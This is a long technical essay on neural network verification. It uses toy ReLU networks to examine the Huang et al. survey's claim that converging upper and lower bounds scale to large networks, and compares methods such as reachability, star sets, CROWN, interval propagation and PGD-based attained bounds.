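# Converging Upper and Lower Bounds in the Verification of Large Neural Networks

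## The claim and the terms it uses

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove what a neural network will output for every input in a given set, which may be infinite. Testing, the more common way to check a network, covers only the inputs that someone tries, so it can miss one that goes wrong. The field grew out of older work on proving computer programs correct. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces that work back to a proof that Alan Turing wrote in 1949 for a program that computes factorials. Recognising a cat in a photograph has no mathematical definition to check a network against, as computing a factorial does, so researchers prove narrower properties. They might show that small changes to a photograph never change its label (robustness), or that a collision-avoidance network always turns an aircraft right when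 an intruder approaches from the left.

Such proofs take a lot of computation, and researchers have asked from the start how large a network they can verify. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) reviewed 202 papers and concluded that most methods can verify only networks far smaller than those in use, while methods whose upper and lower bounds converge on the true value can handle larger ones. Whether that was right, and whether it still is, depends on the meaning of a few terms that authors use in different ways.

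### A network with one hidden neuron

A feed-forward network computes its output in stages, or layers, and nothing flows backwards. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by fixed weights, adds a fixed constant (a bias) to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i computes

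z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i),

where z_{i-1} is the incoming list, W_i the table of weights, b_i the list of biases and σ_i the non-linear function. A popular choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(u) = max(0, u). A ReLU neuron is "off" when its incoming sum is negative and "on" when the sum is positive.

A hidden neuron is one computed value between the network's input and its output. A parameter is a learned weight or bias. People often confuse the two when they talk about a network's size, but the difference is important here.

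The following function is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = x - 2 ReLU(x - 0.5), for x between 0 and 1.

The network has one hidden neuron, ReLU(x - 0.5), and x also reaches the output directly, so f(x) = x - 2ReLU(x - 0.5). (A strictly layered network would need a second neuron, ReLU(x), to carry x forward, but that neuron equals x everywhere between 0 and 1, so the function would be the same.) While x is below 0.5, the neuron is off and f(x) = x, which rises from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5, the neuron is on and f(x) = x - 2(x - 0.5) = 1 - x, which falls back to 0 at x = 1. The true output range is therefore [0, 0.5]. Nobody can read the range of a real network off a graph like this, so a case with a known answer is useful for judging methods.

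The stretch from 0 to 1 is the input region, the set of inputs over which a property must hold. The region is usually a box around one input. For an image classifier, it might contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount ε. The property is a condition on the outputs. For robustness, the correct label must score higher than every other label throughout the box.

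Testing a few points can be misleading even for the tent function f. The claim that f(x) never exceeds 0.4 holds at x = 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, where f equals 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. But it fails for every x strictly between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input region and a property, and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it returns "holds" or "violated" for every property it accepts.

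A verifier can be sound but incomplete. Suppose a crude verifier bounds the two terms of f separately. The first term, x, is at most 1, and the second, -2 ReLU(x - 0.5), is at most 0, so the verifier correctly proves that f(x) is at most 1. But if someone asks whether f(x) stays below 0.6, the verifier has to return "unknown" because its upper bound is 1, even though f(x) does stay below 0.6.

Definitions of soundness and completeness differ slightly between papers. Liu and colleagues call a tool sound if it is always correct when it answers "holds", so a sound tool may still report a violation that doesn't exist. They treat finishing in finite time as a separate property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses stricter definitions, under which a sound tool produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and a complete tool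 produces one or the other in finite time for any network. For tools that are sound, complete and certain to finish, the two sets of definitions are equivalent.

Soundness is also hard to achieve in practice because computers round numbers. Huang and colleagues mention that other researchers had reported several wrong results from Reluplex, an early exact verifier, possibly because of floating-point arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that methods built on sophisticated solvers may inherit heuristics that break soundness.

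The field's annual competition now gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Usually nobody knows the right answer beforehand. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network themselves. Under the 2026 rules, the input has to meet the specification exactly. If the resulting output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers will not use that counterexample to overturn another tool's proof.

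Ladner and colleagues concede that this is a compromise. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while the organisers' reference run uses rounded ones, so a case very close to the boundary can still give different results on different software. The proofs apply to the network as a mathematical function, which the deployed program closely approximates.

### The survey's argument

Huang and colleagues sort verification methods by which of four kinds of guarantee they give. Asking how large f can get makes all four easy to see.

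- **Exact.** The method settles a claim outright. It confirms that f(x) ≤ 0.6 holds everywhere, and it refutes f(x) ≤ 0.4 with a counterexample such as x = 0.5.
- **One-sided.** The method gives a bound from one direction, such as "f(x) is at most 1". That proves any weaker claim, but the user cannot tell how far the bound lies from the true peak.
- **Converging.** The method gives a number that f provably never passes and a number that f provably reaches, and further computation brings them together. It might first place the peak between 0.45 and 0.6, later between 0.49 and 0.51. The user stops when the gap is small enough.
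- **Statistical.** The method attaches a probability to the claim and does without a full proof.

With these kinds in hand, the argument takes the survey only a few lines. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Methods with exact or one-sided guarantees work on small networks, of up to a few thousand hidden neurons.
2. State-of-the-art networks usually contain "at least multi-million hidden neurons".
3. Methods with converging bounds can work with networks on that scale.
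4. Because their upper and lower bounds converge, these methods can handle both output reachability (exactly which outputs the network produces over the input region) and the interval property (whether a given convex set contains all of those outputs).

The figure in premise 1 is rough. Elsewhere in the survey, one-sided methods reach 10,000 hidden neurons. The scale claim also appears in Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, which presents a converging tool called DeepGO. Two of its three authors later worked on the survey. That paper puts the limit at hundreds of neurons for most competing tools and thousands for one, Sherlock. These estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, but all are so far below a million that the argument holds whichever is right. They describe the tools of 2018 to 2020, and the sizes that verifiers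 reach in 2026 may be different.

A more serious complication is that Huang and colleagues credit statistical methods with large networks too. Premise 3 therefore cannot be what sets converging methods apart. What does set them apart is a combination, which appears when the survey's remarks on size stand next to its summary of which methods handle which property:

| Guarantee | Network size, per the survey | Output reachability | Interval property |
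|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | up to a few thousand hidden neurons | yes | yes |
| One-sided | a few thousand, or up to 10,000 | no | yes |
| Converging | large-scale | yes | yes |
| Statistical | large-scale | no | no |

Only converging methods meet every criterion in the table. But exact methods also handle both properties, so the only reason to prefer converging methods over exact ones is the size of the networks they can handle, not premise 4. A user who cares only about the interval property would have little reason to abandon one-sided methods if those methods could handle networks with millions of neurons. The argument depends mostly on premises 1 and 3, which are claims about what software could do at a particular date.

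The survey also introduces premise 3 with the caveat that the large-scale methods "might have other restrictions or limitations". For DeepGO, Huang and colleagues identify the restriction as the number of input dimensions allowed to vary.

### Size in neurons, parameters and input dimensions

That restriction raises a doubt about comparing DeepGO with Reluplex by network size. A verifier such as Reluplex translates the network into constraints, with two variables for every hidden neuron, so its problem grows with each neuron. DeepGO runs the network at chosen inputs. Each run takes longer on a bigger network, but the number of runs depends mainly on how many input values may vary and how much the output can change with them. In their image experiments, Ruan and colleagues let 8 of the 196 pixels in each image vary. Saying that DeepGO handles millions of neurons and Reluplex hundreds therefore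 compares them on a measure that limits Reluplex but has little effect on DeepGO. The ranking could look quite different if the tools were compared by the number of pixels allowed to vary.

Ruan and colleagues defend their choice of measure by arguing that networks have many more hidden neurons than input dimensions. As an example, they say that AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, has nearly 6.5 million neurons. But Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who built AlexNet, report 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their original paper.

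The layer sizes in the reprint make it possible to check. After the input, they are 290,400, 186,624, 64,896, 64,896, 43,264, 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000, which add up to 659,272. The last 1,000 are outputs, so AlexNet has 658,272 hidden neurons. The DeepGO figure is about ten times too high, and the likeliest explanation is a slip in the exponent. (The abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* on the conference's own website has yet another figure, 500,000, which the layer sizes do not support either.)

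The figure of 60 million is a correct count of parameters, not neurons, and AlexNet shows how much the two counts can differ. Its first layer slides 96 filters across the image and reuses the same weights at every position. Each filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, so the layer computes 290,400 neurons with only 34,848 weights. A layer near the other end of the network has just 4,096 neurons, but each takes input from all 4,096 neurons of the layer before, which requires about 16.8 million weights. The first layer therefore has about seventy times as many neurons but several hundred times fewer weights. This means one cannot work out from the parameter count alone how many neurons a constraint-based verifier would have to encode. At two variables per neuron, AlexNet would need about 1.3 million variables, whereas the DeepGO figure would give 13 million.

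The correction also weakens the case for using input dimensions as a measure. AlexNet takes 150,528 numbers as input. A count of 6.5 million neurons would give about 43 neurons per input, while the true count gives a little over 4. The comparison still favours input dimensions, at least for this network, but the margin is modest if every pixel may vary.

AlexNet does not support premise 2, because it has well under one million hidden neurons. The survey cites no source for "multi-million", and Ruan and colleagues cite none for "millions, or even billions". Many later networks are larger than AlexNet, so the premise may well be true of them. Showing this would require neuron counts, but developers usually advertise parameter counts.

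## Output reachability and the interval property

Under Premise 4, methods with converging bounds can handle both output reachability and the interval property. The definitions of these properties look almost the same, but one property is much stronger than the other, and the premise holds in full only for the weaker one.

### The two definitions

Huang and colleagues start from the set of all outputs that a network f can produce over an input region η. Their Definition 10 calls this the output reachable set:

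Reach(f, η) = {f(x) | x ∈ η}.

To build it, one would collect f(x) for every x in the region. For the tent function f(x) = x - 2 ReLU(x - 0.5) on [0, 1], the result is [0, 0.5]. Definition 11 turns this into a yes-or-no question. Given a proposed set Y, verifying output reachability means determining whether

Reach(f, η) = Y.

The equality means that every input in the region produces an output in Y, and that every point of Y is the output of some input in the region.

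The interval property keeps only the demand that no output falls outside. Under Definition 12, Interval(f, η) is any convex set with

Interval(f, η) ⊇ {f(x) | x ∈ η}.

Under Definition 13, someone proposes a convex set Y, and verifying the interval property means determining whether

Y ⊇ {f(x) | x ∈ η}.

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a disc is convex and a ring is not. The name "interval property" is a little misleading, because with several outputs Y can be any convex shape, not just a box. Ideally Y would be the convex hull of the outputs, the smallest convex set that contains them all, but any larger convex set that contains them also satisfies the definition.

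For the tent function, Y = [0, 1] passes the interval test but fails the reachability test, because no input gives 0.8. Y = [0, 0.5] passes both. Y = [0, 0.4] fails both, because f(0.5) = 0.5 lies outside it.

Most work on verification concerns containment. Liu and colleagues define the verification problem as showing that f(x) lies in Y whenever x lies in the input region. This matches Definition 13, except that they also allow a non-convex Y, namely everything outside a forbidden shape. The word "reachability" in a title does not show which problem the paper solves. For example, Huang and colleagues remark that one method for "output reachable set estimation" computes the interval property.

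Containment is enough if an engineer only wants to know that a steering network never commands too sharp a turn. The extra requirement in Definition 11 matters if the engineer also wants to know that the network can produce every command it should, such as full braking.

### The simpler problem of one output

Huang and colleagues also describe the easier task of finding the greatest or least value of a single output, such as the highest confidence a classifier ever gives to one label. They call this "a reachability problem" too. The corresponding task for the interval property is to decide whether a given number is an upper bound on one output.

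DeepGO, Ruan and colleagues' converging tool, solves the easier task. Its user picks a function o that turns the network's list of outputs into one number, and the tool bounds o(f(x)) over the region. The function can be almost anything, such as one that selects a single label's confidence, as long as it is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

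For a network with a single output, the two properties are nearly the same. The usual networks are continuous, and an input box is connected and includes its boundary, so the outputs fill the interval from the minimum to the maximum. Those two values therefore describe the whole reachable set. Because this set is convex, it is also the tightest possible Interval(f, η). For the tent function, knowing that the minimum is exactly 0 and the maximum is exactly 0.5 is enough to answer every question under Definition 11 or Definition 13.

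### How robustness reduces to both properties

To express robustness as containment, Huang and colleagues define, for each label l, the set of outputs on which l wins:

Y_l = {y | y_l ≥ y_j for every j ≠ l}.

Each condition y_l ≥ y_j cuts the output space along a flat boundary, so Y_l is convex. The network is robust if Reach(f, η) lies inside Y_l for some l. For a known l, this is the question in Definition 13 with Y = Y_l.

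A computed Interval(f, η) can replace Reach(f, η), but only to prove robustness. If the larger set lies inside Y_l, the true outputs do too. If part of it lies outside Y_l, that part may consist of outputs the network never produces.

The reduction to reachability requires computing the reachable set Reach(f, η). It is then easy to check whether this set lies inside Y_l. A program that only checked whether Reach(f, η) equals a given Y would be of little help, since the user would first have to guess the right Y.

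The survey defines robustness separately in Definition 8, but the formula contains a slip. It requires that for every input some label scores at least as high as all the others, which is true of every network because any finite list of scores has a highest entry. The intended meaning, given in the prose beside the formula, is that the same label must score highest for all the inputs. The survey's definition also allows ties, whereas Liu and colleagues require the highest score to be strictly greater than the others.

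Robustness involves every output, yet it comes down to the greatest value of one number. Liu and colleagues give a general recipe. If Y consists of all y that satisfy a list of linear conditions Cy ≤ d, then the network meets them all exactly when the largest entry of C f(x) - d never exceeds zero. For robustness, that entry is the lead of the strongest rival:

g(x) = max over j ≠ l of (f_j(x) - f_l(x)).

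If label l scores 5 and its rivals score 3 and 1, then g = -2. If g stays below zero throughout the region, l has the highest score at every point in it. Ruan and colleagues use essentially the same reduction for DeepGO.

The range of a single output can sometimes show that a network's label cannot change. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, a network recognizes a handwritten 0 with 99.95% confidence. They let eight pixels take any value and compute that the confidence ranges from 74.36% to 99.98%. Since the confidences of all ten digits add up to 100%, no other digit can exceed 25.64%, so the label stays the same. They ran the experiment with a tolerance of 0.05, but even if the true minimum were 69.36%, the other digits would share at most 30.64%, and the label still could not change.

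This shortcut works only if the minimum is above 50%. If the confidence in 0 could fall to 40%, one rival might have the remaining 60%, or the nine rivals might split it, with under 7% each. Separating the two cases would require bounds on g.

### What bounds can prove and refute

A converging method gives two bounds on a quantity's maximum. The certified bound is a value that the quantity provably never exceeds, and the attained bound is a value that it reaches at a tested input.

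In the earlier tent function example, the certified bound was at first 0.6, and the input x = 0.45 attained the value 0.45. The certified bound proves that f(x) ≤ 0.7, and the attained value refutes the claim that f(x) ≤ 0.4. The certified bound alone would not refute that claim, because the true peak could be 0.35, and the attained value alone would not prove that f(x) ≤ 0.7, because some untried input could give 0.8.

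The same limitation occurs in practice. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) compares exact and over-approximate analysis on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding mid-air collisions, each with 300 neurons. Over-approximate analysis encloses the true outputs in a larger set. When that set extended beyond the safe outputs, the analysis could not establish that the network was unsafe, and it verified only some of the networks. For one property, exact analysis gave correct answers whenever it finished, but it timed out on three networks.

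Given upper and lower bounds on the maximum of f, the tool cannot decide claims whose threshold falls between them. With bounds of 0.45 and 0.6, for example, it cannot yet decide whether f(x) ≤ 0.5. If more computation tightens the bounds to 0.49 and 0.51, that claim is still open, although the tool can now decide nearly every other claim of this form. Converging bounds eventually settle every threshold except the true maximum itself. If the true maximum is exactly 0.5, the claim that f(x) ≤ 0.5 is true, but the certified upper bound could keep approaching 0.5 without ever reaching it. Converging bounds therefore decide the interval property only up to a tolerance.

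Definition 11 is harder to satisfy, even for one output. A certified upper bound of 0.55 refutes the claim that the reachable set is [0, 0.6], because no input can give 0.6. Confirming the true claim that the set is [0, 0.5] would require the certified and attained bounds to meet exactly at both ends. A method that stops while a gap remains can therefore never confirm the equality that the definition requires. It can still locate each end of the range to within the gap, which is probably all that most users want.

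### Which values between the bounds are reachable

Ruan and colleagues argue that every value between the lower and upper bounds is reachable because the network and the function o are continuous. This is true when the bounds are attained, but not generally when they are only certified.

The argument for attained bounds uses the intermediate value theorem. Suppose input a gives 0.1, input b gives 0.45, and someone wants to know whether any input gives 0.3. Consider the inputs on the straight line from a to b:

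h(t) = f(a + t(b - a)), for t between 0 and 1.

If the region is a box, the whole line lies inside it. The function h starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.45, and it is continuous because it is built from additions, multiplications and ReLUs, which are all continuous. By the intermediate value theorem, h(t) = 0.3 for some t. Such an input can be approximated to any desired precision by repeatedly halving the line and keeping the half whose endpoint values of h lie on either side of 0.3. The same argument works with several input dimensions, since t is still a single number.

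The region has to be connected, meaning in one piece. If the tent function's inputs could come only from [0, 0.1] or [0.4, 0.5], it would produce 0.1 and 0.4 but never 0.25. This can matter for images because stored pixels usually take whole-number values, so the real images near a photograph are separate points. A verifier that treats the region as a solid box may correctly report that an output is reachable from the box even though no stored image produces it.

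The argument does not carry over to certified bounds, because it needs an input that attains each endpoint. A crude verifier might certify that the tent function lies between -1 and 1. Both bounds are correct, but the function never outputs 0.8 or -0.3.

DeepGO's own definition leaves open which kind of bound the user gets. Definition 2 of Ruan and colleagues describes the result as an interval [l, u] with

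l ≥ inf - ε and u ≤ sup + ε,

where inf and sup are the true lower and upper ends of the range and ε is the tolerance. For the tent function with ε = 0.01, the interval [-0.01, 0.51] satisfies both conditions, and so does [0.01, 0.49]. So does [0.2, 0.3], which cannot be what they intended. Their convergence argument shows that each bound should lie close to the true end. But even with that repair, the definition does not fix the side.

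Bounds just outside the true output range contain every output, but some values near the bounds may be unreachable. If the bounds are just inside the range, every value between them is reachable, but some outputs may fall outside them by up to ε. A regulator checking a safety limit therefore needs the outer bounds, while showing that a value is reachable requires the inner ones.

A tool that has both kinds can avoid the ambiguity by reporting four numbers, which DeepGO has the means to do, since it computes both kinds as it runs. If L and U are the certified bounds and a and b the lowest and highest attained values, then for a single output over a connected region

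[a, b] ⊆ Reach(f, η) ⊆ [L, U].

For the tent function, the four numbers might be L = -0.01, a = 0, b = 0.49 and U = 0.51. This statement is correct at every stage of the computation, and converging bounds get no closer to Definition 11 until the gaps close.

### A network with two outputs

With more than one output, even perfect bounds can miss most of what Definition 11 requires. Consider

F(x) = (x, |x|), for x between -1 and 1.

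A small ReLU network has two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x), and outputs their difference, x, and their sum, |x|. As x ranges over [-1, 1], the outputs trace a V with its tips at (-1, 1) and (1, 1) and its point at (0, 0).

Bounding each output separately gives -1 to 1 for x and 0 to 1 for |x|, so all the outputs lie in a rectangle. Bounds on combinations of the outputs can trim it. For instance, |x| - x is never negative, which removes the lower right corner. Suppose, generously, that a tool finds the exact maximum of every linear combination px + q|x|, for all numbers p and q. (Minimums add nothing, because reversing the signs of p and q turns one into the other.)

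Each combination is a straight line on either side of x = 0, so its maximum occurs at x = -1, 0 or 1, where its values are q - p, 0 and q + p. Over the filled triangle with corners (-1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), a linear combination reaches its maximum at a corner, and its values at the corners are the same three. The V and the filled triangle therefore have the same maximum for every p and q, so no set of linear bounds, however exact, can distinguish them.

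They are very different sets. The point (0, 0.5) lies inside the triangle, but F never produces it, because a first output of 0 requires x = 0, which makes the second output 0 as well. F does produce (-0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), whose midpoint is (0, 0.5), but the intermediate value theorem does not guarantee that F reaches that midpoint. As x moves from -0.5 to 0.5, the output travels down one arm of the V and up the other.

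None of this is a problem for the interval property. A convex set that contains the V must also contain the triangle, so the linear bounds provide all the information that Definition 13 requires. Under Definition 11, the same bounds are fully consistent with the false claim that Reach(F, [-1, 1]) is the triangle.

DeepGO is not restricted to linear combinations, so its user could ask about (0, 0.5) directly. One suitable choice of o measures how far an output lies from that point, taking the larger of the differences in the two coordinates:

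max(|x|, ||x| - 0.5|).

Its minimum is 0.25, at x = 0.25 and x = -0.25. A certified lower bound above zero would prove that the point is unreachable, and one above 0.1 would rule out the whole square of side 0.2 centered on it.

In principle, then, one could map the full reachable set by covering the output space with small patches and testing each one. The number of patches makes this infeasible unless the network has only a few outputs. Dividing each of ten outputs into ten intervals would give 10 billion patches, each needing its own optimisation.

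So premise 4 is right about any single number computed from the outputs. Converging bounds locate that number's greatest and least values up to a tolerance, which covers robustness and, more generally, containment in a convex set. The premise is wrong if it means that these bounds give the whole output set of a network with several outputs. Huang and colleagues probably meant the narrower claim, since they describe the guarantee as converging bounds on "a variable" and give the greatest value of one output as an example. But their Definitions 10 and 11 concern the whole set.

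### Exact output sets from star sets

Some exact methods do compute the whole set, at least for small networks. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, represent sets of values as "stars". A star consists of all points of the form

c + α_1 v_1 + ... + α_m v_m,

where c is a fixed centre, v_1 to v_m are fixed directions, and the numbers α_1 to α_m may vary subject to linear inequalities. Any bounded convex shape with flat faces can be written this way.

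Stars make the linear part of a layer quick to compute, because multiplying by the weights and adding the bias changes the centre and the directions but not the inequalities. The older polyhedron method, as Liu and colleagues implement it, converts the shape to a list of corners, moves every corner and converts the result back. Tran and colleagues report that their exact algorithm ran more than 70 times faster than the polyhedron approach.

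At the ReLU step, if a neuron's incoming sum is positive for some points in the star and negative for others, the algorithm splits the star in two where the sum is zero. It leaves the positive part unchanged and sets that neuron's value to zero throughout the negative part.

For F, the incoming sums of the two hidden neurons are x and -x, which form a single star with centre (0, 0), direction (1, -1) and α between -1 and 1. Here α is simply the input x. Splitting on the first neuron gives two cases:

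- When α ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs α and the second outputs 0, so F = (α, α), the right arm of the V.
- When α < 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs -α, so F = (α, -α), the left arm.

Together the two stars form exactly the V. Both still depend on the original α, so the method can also trace any bad output back to its inputs. If a safety rule required the second output to be at most 0.5, the first star would violate it for α > 0.5 and the second for α < -0.5. These two ranges give the complete set of counterexamples, whereas an attained value gives only one.

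Splitting can make the computation slow. Each neuron can double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons may need 2^N of them. F has two neurons that could each cause a split, but it needs only two stars, because the sign of x also fixes the sign of -x. Tran and colleagues observe that real networks also usually need far fewer stars than the worst case. For an ACAS Xu network, the worst case would be 2^300 stars, a number with 91 digits, yet exact runs on these networks often finish. Running on several processor cores, the exact star algorithm verified them about 19 times faster than Reluplex on average.

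According to *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), a parallel algorithm can find every piece of the output set for networks with thousands of neurons, but most modern networks have at least ten times as many. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes the exact star method as often infeasible for very large networks. The usual alternative is approximate stars, which enclose the true set instead of splitting it, so they can prove only containment.

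A different representation can make the set smaller to store. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which represent each undecided ReLU with binary variables. The description grows in proportion to the number of undecided neurons instead of doubling with each one. The set may still contain many pieces, because each combination of binary values may represent a separate piece. For harder cases, the paper replaces some of the exact ReLUs with looser approximations.

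Computing the whole set can also be wasteful when the question is only about containment. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) tests another exact method on ACAS Xu. On a property with a large input region, the method was slower than ReluVal, which bounds the outputs without constructing the exact set, because the region produced so many pieces. But a second property involved the same networks and output sets, so the method could reuse the sets it had already computed.

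## One-sided bounds and converging bounds

To prove containment, a verifier needs only a certified bound, which it can compute in a single pass through the network. The simplest method is interval propagation, which works forward layer by layer, computing a range guaranteed to contain each number in the network.

Suppose the values v entering a layer lie between l and u. In the notation of Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, the weighted sums Wv + b then lie within

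W(l + u)/2 + b ± |W|(u - l)/2,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The part before the ± is the sum at the centre of the box, and the part after it is the furthest the sum can move from there. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it turns the range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

For the tent function f(x) = x - 2 ReLU(x - 0.5) on [0, 1], the neuron's input x - 0.5 lies in [-0.5, 0.5] and its output lies in [0, 0.5]. The upper bound on f is therefore 1 - 0 = 1, and the lower bound is 0 - 2(0.5) = -1. The resulting interval, [-1, 1], is four times as wide as the true range, [0, 0.5]. The bounds are loose because x appears twice in the formula and interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent. The upper bound of 1 combines x = 1 with a neuron output of 0, although the output is 0 only when x is at most 0.5.

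### Linear bounds and the triangle

Linear bounds keep some of that information. Let z be the sum entering a ReLU, with l < 0 < u, so that the neuron is unstable (on for some inputs and off for others). Two straight lines enclose the bent graph of the ReLU:

s z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l), for any slope s between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the bend. A neuron that is always on or always off needs no approximation, since its graph is a straight line.

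*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, a method that uses these lines to work backwards from the output. For an upper bound, CROWN replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. This gives an upper bound on the output that is linear in the values of the previous layer. CROWN repeats the step until only the inputs are left, then maximises the linear expression over the input box by setting each input with a positive coefficient to the top of its range and the rest to the bottom. DeepPoly, another widely used method, is mathematically identical to CROWN, according to Baader and colleagues.

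The method also needs l and u for every neuron, which it computes by the same backward procedure, starting with the first layer. For m layers of n neurons each, the total work is proportional to m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

In the tent function, the ReLU has a coefficient of -2, so the upper bound on f uses the lower line:

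f(x) ≤ x - 2s(x - 0.5) = (1 - 2s)x + s.

This expression equals s at x = 0 and 1 - s at x = 1, so the certified maximum is the larger of the two. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give 1, while a slope of 0.5 gives 0.5, the true maximum. The lower bound on f uses the upper line, which here is 0.5x, so it equals x - 2(0.5x) = 0, which is exact for any s.

A good slope can therefore halve the bound without extra computation, but it is hard to identify in advance. CROWN sets s to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. The rule improved certified bounds by up to 26% over Fast-Lin, an older method that always sets s = u/(u - l). On the tent function, however, Fast-Lin's rule gives the perfect slope of 0.5, while CROWN's gives 1. The area is (s l² + (1 - s)u²)/2, which is the same for every slope when u = |l|, so minimising it cannot determine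 the slope in this case. Newer verifiers often treat the slope as a number to optimise, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes.

One can also avoid choosing a slope by keeping both extreme lower lines, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. With the upper line, they form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. For the tent function, the two lower lines give f(x) ≤ x and f(x) ≤ 1 - x. Since x and 1 - x can't both be greater than 0.5, this "triangle relaxation" finds the true maximum of 0.5. But maximising the output subject to a triangle for every unstable neuron is a linear program, and solving it takes much longer than CROWN's substitutions.

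How tight a bound is also depends on how the network computes its function. The tent function is equal to 0.5 - ReLU(x - 0.5) - ReLU(0.5 - x), and for a network in that form, intervals alone prove that f(x) ≤ 0.5, since neither ReLU can be negative, though the lower bound is still loose, at -0.5. Interval bounds are often weak on ordinary networks, but Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks until the interval bound was tight. However, Baader and colleagues cite a proof that no ReLU network gives exact interval bounds on every sub-interval for a function that switches between rising and falling, as the tent function does at its peak.

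### Attained bounds from adversarial attacks

The methods above give only certified bounds. To get an attained bound, someone has to run the network.

Adversarial attacks are a convenient way to choose the inputs. An attack searches the region for an input that makes the network fail, usually by pushing some output as high or as low as possible. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, starts at some input and calculates how a small change in each input value would affect the output. It then takes a step in the most promising direction, moves back to the edge of the region if the step went outside, and repeats.

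On the tent function, an attack that starts at x = 0.05 with steps of 0.2 visits 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65, where f equals 0.25, 0.45 and 0.35. The last point is past the peak, where the slope is negative, so the next step leads back to 0.45. The attained bound is 0.45, and smaller steps would bring it closer to 0.5. On a function with several peaks, the attack may climb a low one and miss a higher one, so its failure to find a bad input doesn't prove that none exists.

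Running both CROWN and the attack places the peak between 0.45 and 1. These bounds are two-sided but do not yet converge, because CROWN returns 1 every time it runs with the same slope.

### What convergence requires

Huang and colleagues do not spell out what makes bounds converge, so the conditions are worth writing out. Let v be the true maximum of some quantity over the input region. After k rounds of work, a method has a certified bound U_k and an attained bound A_k. The bounds converge if

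- A_k ≤ v ≤ U_k for every k,
- U_1 ≥ U_2 ≥ U_3 ≥ ... and A_1 ≤ A_2 ≤ A_3 ≤ ..., and
- U_k - A_k tends to 0 as k grows.

The middle condition is easy to meet, because a program can always keep the best bounds it has found so far. It ensures that each sequence of bounds converges, but not that both converge to the same value. If the attack on the tent function uses ever smaller steps while the certified bound stays at 1, the bounds never get worse, but the gap shrinks towards 0.5 instead of 0. Huang and colleagues call methods "anytime" if they return valid, steadily improving bounds whenever the user stops them. This property is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the gap shrinks to 0.

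Even crude intervals can converge if the verifier cuts up the input region. Divide [0, 1] into equal pieces of width h, with 2, 4, 8 or more pieces. On a piece from p to p + h, intervals give

f(x) ≤ p + h - 2 ReLU(p - 0.5).

The largest of these bounds is 0.5 + h, from the piece that starts at 0.5. The certified maximum is therefore 1 with two pieces, 0.75 with four and 0.625 with eight. The network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the gap between the upper and lower bounds is h, which halves each time the number of pieces doubles. The gap tends to zero but remains positive for any finite number of pieces.

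### Tolerances and thresholds

In practice, the user picks a tolerance δ, and the method stops once U_k - A_k ≤ δ. For the tent function with δ = 0.01, interval splitting stops at 128 pieces, with a certified bound of about 0.508. Convergence guarantees that the method will eventually reach any positive tolerance, but not how soon. For a network with n inputs, halving every side of the box multiplies the number of pieces by 2^n.

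Deciding a claim requires only that both bounds lie on the same side of the threshold, so the gap between them can be large. The first interval pass proves that f(x) ≤ 2, even though the bounds are still 0.5 apart. Proving that f(x) ≤ 0.6 takes 16 pieces, compared with the 128 needed for the tolerance of 0.01. For robustness, a verifier can stop as soon as its certified upper bound on the strongest rival's lead is negative, even if the true lead is known only roughly.

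A method that stops at its tolerance can also leave a true claim undecided. For example, it cannot confirm that f(x) ≤ 0.503 with 128 pieces, although it could with 512.

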